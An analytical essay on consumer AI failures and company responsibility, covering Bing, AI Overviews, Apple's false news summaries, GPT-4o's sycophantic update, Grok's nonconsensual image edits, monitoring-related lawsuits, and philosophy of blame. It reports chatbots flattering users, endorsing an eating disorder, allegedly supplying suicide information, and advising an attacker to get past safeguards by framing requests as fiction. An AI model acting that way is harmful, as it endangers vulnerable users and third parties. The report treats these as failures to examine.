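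Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages, so the cap made little difference to most users. The fix was crude but did not depend on a filter recognising a hostile reply. Microsoft raised the per-conversation cap to six within days, and by 25 March it stood at 20 (Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023)). Microsoft had first reported trouble in sessions shorter than that, so by then it must have been relying on other changes to the chatbot.

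### AI Overviews: correct links to a joke

AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Google began offering them in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, and in May 2024 it extended them to everyone in the United States, including people who had not opted in (PPC Land).

Within days, people were sharing absurd examples. One Overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post published on 30 May, Google said the glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. It traced the advice on rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, one of the few pages to address the question.

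Before launch, Google's staff had attacked the feature to find flaws, tried it on samples of typical queries and run it on a small share of real searches. These tests missed unusual questions for which the web offers little except jokes. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, for example, so a sample of typical queries was unlikely to include it.

The company had also built Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results, and argued that they therefore generally don't make things up as chatbots do. The answer about rocks met that standard, since a web page supported it and the Overview linked to the page correctly. Comparing an answer with its source can reveal an invented claim but not an unreliable source. The doctors who used CORA were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when its sources seemed to support it.

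Google blamed the errors on a shortage of good web pages, misread language, and searches that seemed designed to produce errors. It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. That complaint is fair, and the fakes make the extent of the problem hard to measure. As far as anyone has shown, the real examples caused more ridicule than injury, though less ridiculous errors could have misled people making ordinary searches.

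Google kept AI Overviews and made more than a dozen changes. It limited its use of satire and forum posts as sources, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of question, including some about health.

Google also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That figure covers only content that Google classed as harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, not answers that were wrong. Google said its tests found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts it already showed above some results, but it did not publish an accuracy rate for either.

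### Apple's news summaries: false headlines under the BBC's name

When an iPhone receives several notifications from one app, Apple's software can combine them into a short summary. In December 2024, it combined three BBC News alerts into a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody. The summary's other two parts, about Syria and South Korea, gave readers no reason to doubt the first.

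The summaries were optional and worked only on recent iPhones. 9to5Mac noted that users could tap a summary to see the original alerts, but people read notifications at a glance, and many would have had no reason to tap.

The BBC's journalists had written and checked the original headlines. Apple's software rewrote them after the BBC had sent them out and displayed the summaries beside the BBC's logo, so they appeared to come from the BBC, which had no chance to review them. Apple's staff could hardly have reviewed them either. Willison (2024) understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries, so the phone's owner would have been the first person to read them.

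More false headlines followed. One alert named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before the match took place, and another said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay (Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025)). A summary of a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu read "Netanyahu arrested".

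These errors misled readers and harmed both the men they described and the publishers whose names they carried. A reader could open the alert to check the claim, but Nadal would not have known which phones had displayed the one about him.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the BBC complained to Apple in December and got no response until January, when Apple promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Publishers and press groups objected that a label was not enough. In mid-January, about five weeks after the complaint, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. In other apps, it put them in italics and warned that they might contain mistakes. Apple promised improvements but did not publicly explain what had gone wrong.

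Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No language model can meet that standard, and human editors don't meet it either. Willison took the more reasonable position that it was irresponsible to have a model summarise headlines without human review. An even simpler option was for Apple to leave the headlines alone. A headline is already a summary written by one person and usually checked by another. To save readers a few seconds, the feature replaced it with an unchecked one.

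Apple restored summaries for news apps later in 2025 with iOS 26. Users had to opt in, and Apple warned them that summaries might change a headline's meaning. The warning alerts readers but does little to help the BBC, because summaries could still change the meaning of its headlines.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply celebrated the "clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

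OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account any of the six companies has given of its own mistake. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several measures, called reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give in ChatGPT, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful alone, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

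The update then went through four kinds of review:

| Review before launch | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, with some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | No test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some found the model's behaviour "slightly off"; none named sycophancy as the problem |
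| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good results. Managers launched it anyway because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite the testers' doubts. The doubts were vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. But the good test results were weak evidence about sycophancy because no test measured it, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's published rules for its models also prohibit sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

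The user trial was also weak because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model trained to please people will probably do well on such a measure even if its answers are not good for them. The expert testers were the only reviewers whose judgment did not depend on whether the model pleased them, and OpenAI gave them too little weight.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

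Users who came to ChatGPT in distress or with a bad plan were most at risk. OpenAI acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this. Nobody knows how many people acted on encouragement that ChatGPT should not have given them during those few days.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and user ratings were good. It also added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address the failure well, but the rollback itself was only a partial fix. Transluce later found that GPT-4o, almost certainly in a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn, reinforced delusions or mania in more than two thirds of simulated conversations.

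### Grok: editing photographs of other people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025 X added a button that let users edit pictures posted there with Grok. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath. The woman did not have to use Grok, agree to the edit or know about it.

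In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok's account had posted over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the account's 4.6 million images in that period and classified them with the help of an AI tool. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million in total. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total, though from chance variation in the sample alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

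The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women, and conservatively estimated that they made up 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days, or 41%. The campaign group's estimate of 3 million over 11 days is higher mostly because it included men and children, and its definition covered people in swimwear or underwear. The group also did not examine users' requests, so its total includes pictures of invented people and perhaps some that users made of themselves. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images.

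xAI could have foreseen this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had warned in August 2025 that its image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people. The safeguards were not new either. In 2022 OpenAI's software for DALL·E 2 was already rejecting uploaded photographs of realistic faces. That rule would have ruled out harmless edits too, but xAI could have refused only the edits that removed clothes.

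Musk blamed the users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Those users did choose to make the content, which sets Grok apart from the other five cases. But xAI's software made the pictures and its account published them, so the company had two chances to stop each one.

X's restrictions came in stages, as governments intervened:

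| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry ordered X to review Grok's safeguards |
| 9 January | X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers; the separate Grok app still made images for free |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation; X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
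| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation |

The first restriction limited who could make the pictures, but Grok would still make the same ones for anyone who still had access. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X did not restrict the edits themselves until 14 January, about three weeks after it added the button.

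The new rules also left gaps. Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a later round. The flood of public posts had largely stopped by then, so X had dealt with the most visible part of the problem first. (The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps.)

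### Users, third parties and the speed of the remedy

| Release | Who was harmed or at risk | Main remedy | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Mainly third parties: researchers and groups it insulted | Withdrew the demo | 2 days from launch |
| Bing chat | Users | Limited the length of conversations | 10 days from launch |
| AI Overviews | Users | Limited the sources and topics | 2 weeks from launch |
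| Apple's summaries | Readers, publishers and people in the news | Withdrew the feature for news apps, added warnings elsewhere | 5 weeks from the BBC's complaint |
| GPT-4o update | Users | Restored the previous version | 3 days from full release |
| Grok image editing | Third parties, mostly women | Limited who could make images, then which ones | 3 weeks from the new button |

Apple and X took longest to act, and in both cases many of the people harmed were not users. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Galactica is an exception, since Meta withdrew it in two days. One plausible reason for the delay is that companies watch ratings and usage closely, but people who don't use a product can't rate its answers. A feature that digitally undresses strangers may even raise usage. The BBC and several governments had to press Apple and X to act.

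Ratings can also mislead a company about its users' interests. Bing's ratings were good in the week of Roose's conversation, and good ratings were a main reason for launching the GPT-4o update.

Some remedies also worked more completely than others. OpenAI could change GPT-4o for everyone overnight. Apple shipped its change in a software update, so phones without the update presumably kept generating false headlines. Meta could close Galactica's website but could not take back the model. Warnings are the easiest remedy to add but did the least. Galactica showed one with every answer, and Meta still closed the site.

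All six cases became news, which makes them a poor guide to how often consumer AI fails. Most of the errors were funny, shocking or obviously wrong, so they made good screenshots. A plausible answer about insulin that leaves out the earlier dose would attract no attention, even if it hurt more people than the advice about glue. The six cases also leave out some of the most serious allegations against chatbots, including those in families' lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes AI companions.

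Successful checks rarely become news. If a tester's doubts had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a different update, the public would probably never have heard about it. Hundreds of millions of people also used these products without noticing any incident. To compare the companies fairly, outsiders would need to know how often each product gave a harmful answer and how often it was used. Of the six companies, only Google published a rate after its failure, and that rate did not count wrong answers.

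## Must a company act on what its monitoring finds?

A company that monitors its chatbot's users will sometimes find signs that one of them is about to hurt somebody. Nobody reviews the chatbot's answers before the user gets them, but people may read the conversation afterwards. Software flags it, an employee looks at it, and someone decides whether to leave the user alone, ban the account, alert a relative or call the police. Bereaved families have sued OpenAI over deaths including a suicide and those in two mass shootings. Their suits raise the question of what the company owed to anyone once it had, or could have had, such signs.

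### From a flag to a phone call

*Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how OpenAI handles threats of violence. Classifiers, other AI models and blocklists flag suspicious conversations. Trained staff then read each one in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, and dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. If a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

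This commitment is firmer than the one OpenAI made in August 2025, when it wrote only that it "may refer" imminent threats. The criteria are also looser. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company now relied less heavily than before on the target, means and timing of planned violence, because a user may never mention all of them to ChatGPT.

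OpenAI treats suicide differently. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since begun to alert people close to the user, but only if the alerts have been set up in advance. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a warning, and since May 2026 adults have been able to choose a trusted contact. A small team reviews each alert to a trusted contact before it goes out, and aims to do so in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no transcript.

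OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company also planned to restrict answers about past mass attacks and to let ChatGPT end conversations with people who fixate on violence. With 1.2 billion users, 200 referrals is about one for every 6 million people. That could be far too few or far too many. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison.

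Anthropic reports that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, and the overturned bans were about 0.4% of the total. The error rate is hard to infer from either percentage, because many people never appeal and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

Anthropic's current privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lets it share conversations with the police on its own "good faith belief", according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The change may be small, since ConductAtlas read the earlier policy as already allowing disclosure when Anthropic thought safety required it. The clause permits Anthropic to call the police, whereas OpenAI's April rules come close to promising that OpenAI will. When the police ask for user data, OpenAI provides it only in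 response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, with claims of negligence and product liability.

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They say it encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's monitoring software scored his messages for self-harm as he sent them. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that, according to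 the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages and the company did not intervene.

The Raines also allege that before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations when the software detected suicidal thoughts or planning. If that is right, the software had once responded to flags without an employee having to read them, and OpenAI removed that response but kept collecting the flags.

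OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, found information about suicide elsewhere, and told ChatGPT that people he asked for help ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he got around the warnings by pretending he was creating a character, and he broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

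Some of these points are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but they are a weaker answer to the allegation about monitoring. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it also makes a flag on his account more important. If ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times, some part of the system detected the danger more than 100 times. The appeal to the terms of use is the least persuasive, because the people most likely to break a rule against discussing self-harm are those considering it, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to support them when they bring it up.

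When the messages were flagged, OpenAI had not yet introduced alerts to parents, and it did not send self-harm cases to the police. It could still have ended the conversations or had somebody read them. No one can know whether either step would have saved Adam, and a person reading his messages would have faced a difficult decision with few good options, but the company's own choices had limited those options.

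The lawsuit is ongoing. The parents' account is an allegation and OpenAI's is a defence.

### The shootings at Florida State and Tumbler Ridge

A gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in April 2025. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also contested a free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

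"Could not have known" might mean that no employee read the conversations, or that an employee who read them would have seen nothing alarming. The first is a much weaker defence, because OpenAI decides how many conversations its employees read.

OpenAI can't make the first argument about the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 its software flagged the ChatGPT account of a local teenager who had been describing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and O'Leary writes that they did not identify "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

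In its suit, filed on 21 September 2026, the provincial government alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Survivors, witnesses and victims' families have also filed dozens of suits, 30 of them announced in one week in September. British Columbia's premier blamed those 30 on OpenAI walking out of mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

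Altman wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, and O'Leary told the Canadian government that under the newer criteria the company would refer the same account. These concessions may carry less weight in court than in the town. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from improving.

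So far the litigation has mostly been about where the cases should be heard and what the public may see. In September OpenAI argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations and allowed only narrow redactions, including guidance on making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Her ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

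Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These responses are some evidence that the model behaved well, although Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards. They are also evidence of how many warning signs there were, since an ordinary user would not be refused 1,800 times.

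OpenAI also says she disliked its updates in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, ChatGPT may have played a smaller part in the last months before the attack, but that doesn't help OpenAI defend what it decided in June.

### What the law asks of therapists

In American law, people usually have no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else, even when giving a warning would be no burden. The main exception is for people who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim.

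The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who held the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police.

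The duty therefore rests on two things. The therapist has taken on some responsibility for the danger by treating the patient. The therapist also either knows about the danger or would know with ordinary professional care, so a therapist can't escape the duty by not listening.

California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Rules differ in other states, and some allow a warning without requiring one.

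OpenAI says it has no such duty because it is not a psychotherapist, and in most conversations the difference is obvious. A therapist accepts a particular patient, meets them repeatedly and can ask what they meant, while OpenAI lets almost anyone open an account and its reviewers read text written by someone they have never met. It would be strange for a court to find that one company has a special relationship with 1.2 billion people.

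The difference shrinks once a case has reached OpenAI's investigators. By then a trained person has read the conversation, mental health experts may have helped assess it, and the company knows something about that particular user. The user may also have told ChatGPT things that no therapist has heard. A duty that began only when a reviewer had found a serious threat would cover perhaps a few hundred cases a quarter, going by OpenAI's referrals. That seems a reasonable extension of *Tarasoff*, though a court would have to be willing to adopt it.

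Even then, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might lose. The public accounts of June 2025 describe scenarios involving gun violence but no named target. A Californian therapist who had heard the same things might not be liable either. The complaints that Corley ordered the plaintiffs to publish may show that the attacker was more specific. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting in February. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police released the man despite receiving a call about him.

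But the rule about strangers protects bystanders, and the families say OpenAI was not one because ChatGPT's replies helped the attacker. If they can prove that, they have a claim that does not depend on any duty to warn and is closer to a claim about a dangerous product. The Raines' case is different because the person in danger was OpenAI's own user. They need to show that OpenAI owed him care, which is easier to argue than a duty to strangers. However, American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, except institutions such as hospitals and jails that have the person in their charge.

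### Is it safer not to look?

OpenAI can plead ignorance in the Florida shooting but not in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff read the conversations, as one would want them to. If courts made companies liable only for what an employee actually knew, a company could, unfortunately, reduce its liability by employing fewer people to read conversations. The 377 flags on Adam Raine's account would then matter less because nobody had looked at them.

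A company that doesn't monitor also takes a legal risk, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and that can include looking for problems. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week, so it would struggle to argue that such cases are unforeseeable. A company that had never monitored its users could at least argue that doing so was impractical or too invasive, but one whose software had flagged the same teenager hundreds of times would have to explain why it collected that information without acting on it.

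Publishing a procedure may add to a company's risk of liability. Under American law, someone who undertakes to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, typically if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. OpenAI's April rules in effect describe what it undertakes to do. But the pupils in Tumbler Ridge are unlikely to have relied on a chatbot company's review team, and OpenAI published those rules after they died.

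California's rule for therapists suggests a better arrangement, because it tells them what to do and protects them if they do it. A legislature could similarly require large chatbot companies to look for a short list of serious dangers, employ enough people to review the flags, and decide within a fixed time whether to report. A company would be protected from lawsuits if it followed this procedure in good faith, even when it guessed wrong, but not if it ignored its flags or arranged not to have any. The protection would have to cover reasonable decisions not to report as well as decisions to report. Otherwise companies would report everyone who worried them and leave the police to work out who was dangerous.

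### Privacy and false reports

According to Futurism journalist Al-Sibai, many people were furious when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI's staff could read their conversations and report them. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German news site heise online asked whether the company scanned everyone's conversations, including those of paying customers, and which country's police it would call. Software can't find a rare threat without examining many harmless conversations, whose users have done nothing to justify the scrutiny.

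The lawyer Kyla Lee concludes from Corley's ruling that conversations with a chatbot are the company's records, which the company can choose to disclose (Lee (2026), *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*). Corley did not go quite that far. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law limiting what service providers may disclose, applies to ChatGPT. If the Act does not apply, users will depend more on what the company's own policy promises.

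Monitoring could also make people less safe. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them, or switch to a downloadable model that no company monitors. Opponents of the *Tarasoff* rule made a similar argument about patients, and it is hard to measure how many people stay silent. Therapy has continued under the rule, though, perhaps partly because therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, so the patient can decide what to say. OpenAI explains the limits of its confidentiality in blog posts and policies that most users will never read, but it could also state them in a sentence in the chat window.

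Privacy is a stronger objection to some responses than to others. An alert without a transcript, sent to a friend the user has chosen, reveals little and has the user's consent. A police referral reveals more and lacks that consent, and a mistaken one can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a novel. A reviewer may be unable to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack, because both may present mass shootings as fiction. The Canadian Press, citing Mother Jones, reported that ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge attacker she could get past its safeguards this way.

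Because planned attacks are extremely rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people. Human reviewers can remove many of these errors, but not all. OpenAI's looser criteria should lead it to report more real attackers and also more people who would never have hurt anyone.

The lawsuits make this trade-off hard to see because a court looks at the one conversation that came before a massacre, not at the others that read just as badly in June 2025 but weren't followed by violence. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, one would need to know how many of those other conversations there were. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027, and the most useful thing it could include is what the police found when they followed up its referrals.

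Banning a user is a poor compromise between calling the police and doing nothing. It protects the company's service better than it protects potential victims, because the user can open another account or go to a competitor. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company banned the user without alerting anyone who could have helped.

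## Who is to blame in principle when nobody reviewed the output?

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's software had flagged the user, so the company had a decision to defend. Most harmful answers involve no such decision. If a chatbot tells a parent to give a diabetic child more insulin, for example, no filter flags the advice and no employee reads it. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whom to blame for this kind of harm, mostly using elevators, airliners and weapons as examples.

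### What blame requires

According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a person can be blamed only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can choose freely among alternatives.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, frames the same conditions as excuses, so that people are to blame for what they cause unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He limits both excuses. Ignorance doesn't excuse a manager who avoided finding out or carelessly failed to. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean only that they didn't decide which options they had.

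In the insulin case, the parent controls the injection and the developer's engineers may know that such errors happen, but nobody has both the control and the knowledge.

Blaming the model for an answer it wrote serves no purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards, but that the model is not an appropriate subject of moral responsibility. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a similar point about computers in 1996 and repeated it with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing.

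### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines, under which the manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. People blame a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle, but they blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

He argues that learning machines break this rule. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. It learns by trial and error, so it will inevitably make some mistakes.

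A human supervisor wouldn't solve the problem either. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every result. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

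Chatbots fit this argument only partly. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can test the same model the public will use, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. But nobody can predict a neural network's output by reading its weights, and people often ask chatbots because they have no expert available.

The obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to release the system knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this example to show that someone can be responsible because of an earlier decision. Thompson likewise thinks that executives are responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of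 that kind were probable.

Matthias anticipated this reply. He allowed that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings, but called that a different point. In a footnote he added that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle responsibility.

He is right that an error rate can't show who is to blame for one particular answer. But people can deserve blame for a policy without knowing whom it will hurt, just as a restaurant that stops checking its refrigerators doesn't know which customer will fall ill. Cooper and colleagues also object to treating an error rate as a fact of nature. If engineers promise that a program will detect tumours with 94% accuracy and it does, they might excuse every missed tumour as expected, even though people decided that 94% was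 good enough.

The reply still justifies blaming the company only if releasing the chatbot was unreasonable. If the chatbot's answers helped far more people than they hurt, and the company had taken every reasonable precaution, the child could be injured without anyone being to blame, as happens with the rare side effects of a good vaccine. This kind of responsibility gap is familiar. As Matthias notes, societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

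Others deny that there is a gap even for killer robots. Simpson and Müller argue in a 2016 paper that engineered systems have a "tolerance level", which helps explain who is to blame for a malfunction. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) summarises their view as being that the operator or a defence contractor may be to blame, depending on the context. Simpson also argues, on a project page of the Blavatnik School of Government, that regulation can close the gap by creating moral responsibilities. This argument works best when a public body decides how much failure to tolerate, but for a general chatbot's medical answers, the developer mostly decides.

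### Many hands

Even if a company should not have released a model, it can be hard to say who in the company is to blame. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that responsibility seems to belong to none of them. Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which companies assemble from parts that other companies wrote. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made the problem worse, because a business can now build on a model that another company trained without a specific use in mind.

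Engineers, testers and managers all handled OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. As far as anyone knows, none of them wanted ChatGPT to praise someone for starving. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how this can lead to "mutual deflection". Nobody controls a particular output, so everyone involved can point to the system's complexity and play down their own part.

Thompson thinks people give up on individual blame too early. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone. Companies use a version of this excuse when they release a model because a competitor would have done so anyway. He also recommends describing the failure more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill, but easy to find out who skipped the usual safety precautions. Likewise, an investigator could ask who decided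 not to test a chatbot for missing insulin warnings.

An injured family can seek compensation from the company without identifying which employees were at fault, so the problem of many hands is not much of an obstacle within one company. It matters more when a developer and an operator each blame the other. Thompson does not object to fining companies, whether or not a company can be a moral agent. He objects to stopping there, because the cost then falls on employees regardless of fault, and only individuals can carry out reforms.

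Thompson admits that the damage often exceeds what the individuals involved can fairly be blamed for, even together. He therefore proposes making named people responsible for finding and correcting an organisation's structural defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These people would need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because those who know most about a company tend to depend on it. They would also need to be hard to bypass, unlike the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI.

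### The moral crumple zone

When many people share control of a system, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

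One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

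When the public uses generative AI directly, there is no operator, such as a pilot, to blame, so the nearest person is the user. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat" and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. The parent at home is in a similar position, because OpenAI's terms make the parent responsible for evaluating an answer that leaves out the one fact the parent needs.

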